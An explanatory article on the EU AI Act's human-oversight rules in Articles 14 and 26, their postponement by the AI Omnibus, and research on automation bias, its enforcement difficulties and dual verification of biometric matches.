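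According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of their own possible automation bias;
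- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The last requirement can be hard to meet for an agent that is halfway through changing a database.

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the Act gives private users no oversight duties, and she lists oversight of more autonomous agents as an open question. Article 14 sets no limit on working hours and requires no breaks.

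Companies were due to comply with the high-risk obligations from 2 August 2026, but six days before that date, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect and postponed them. The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed sensitive areas (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), and from August 2028 to systems covered by product-safety law (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

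### Why awareness is a weak remedy

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that an overseer's awareness of automation bias doesn't remove some of its causes, including tiredness, workload, time pressure and screen design.

The International AI Safety Report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. A better interface could make corrections quicker, but a notice about automation bias would not. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors, and a notice might conceivably help with that.

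The Act also places the explicit duty on the provider, which has less control over working conditions than the deployer. The provider can change the interface and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each overseer handles and how long they work. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers plausibly share the duty through Article 26, though the article doesn't mention automation bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will just print a notice to make overseers aware of the bias, and think the law should require measures that reduce it.

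Such measures could go too far. A provider worried about fines might design a system that encourages overseers to reject its output, and overseers would then reject good recommendations along with bad ones. To detect this, a company would have to count both the good recommendations rejected and the bad ones accepted, as in the signal-detection experiments.

Enforcement would also be difficult. A single wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, because a careful person can make mistakes too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at how quickly someone approved a series of decisions. The court would still need to know which decisions were wrong.

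They illustrate this with a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75 percent of the men's. If an overseer approves the list, the approval looks the same whether the overseer deferred to the system or examined the candidates and judged the selection fair.

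Article 14 requires more than awareness for one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although national or EU law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum. Cymek's experiments suggest that separate checks matter, because a second person who knows a colleague has already confirmed the match may spend less time looking at the face.
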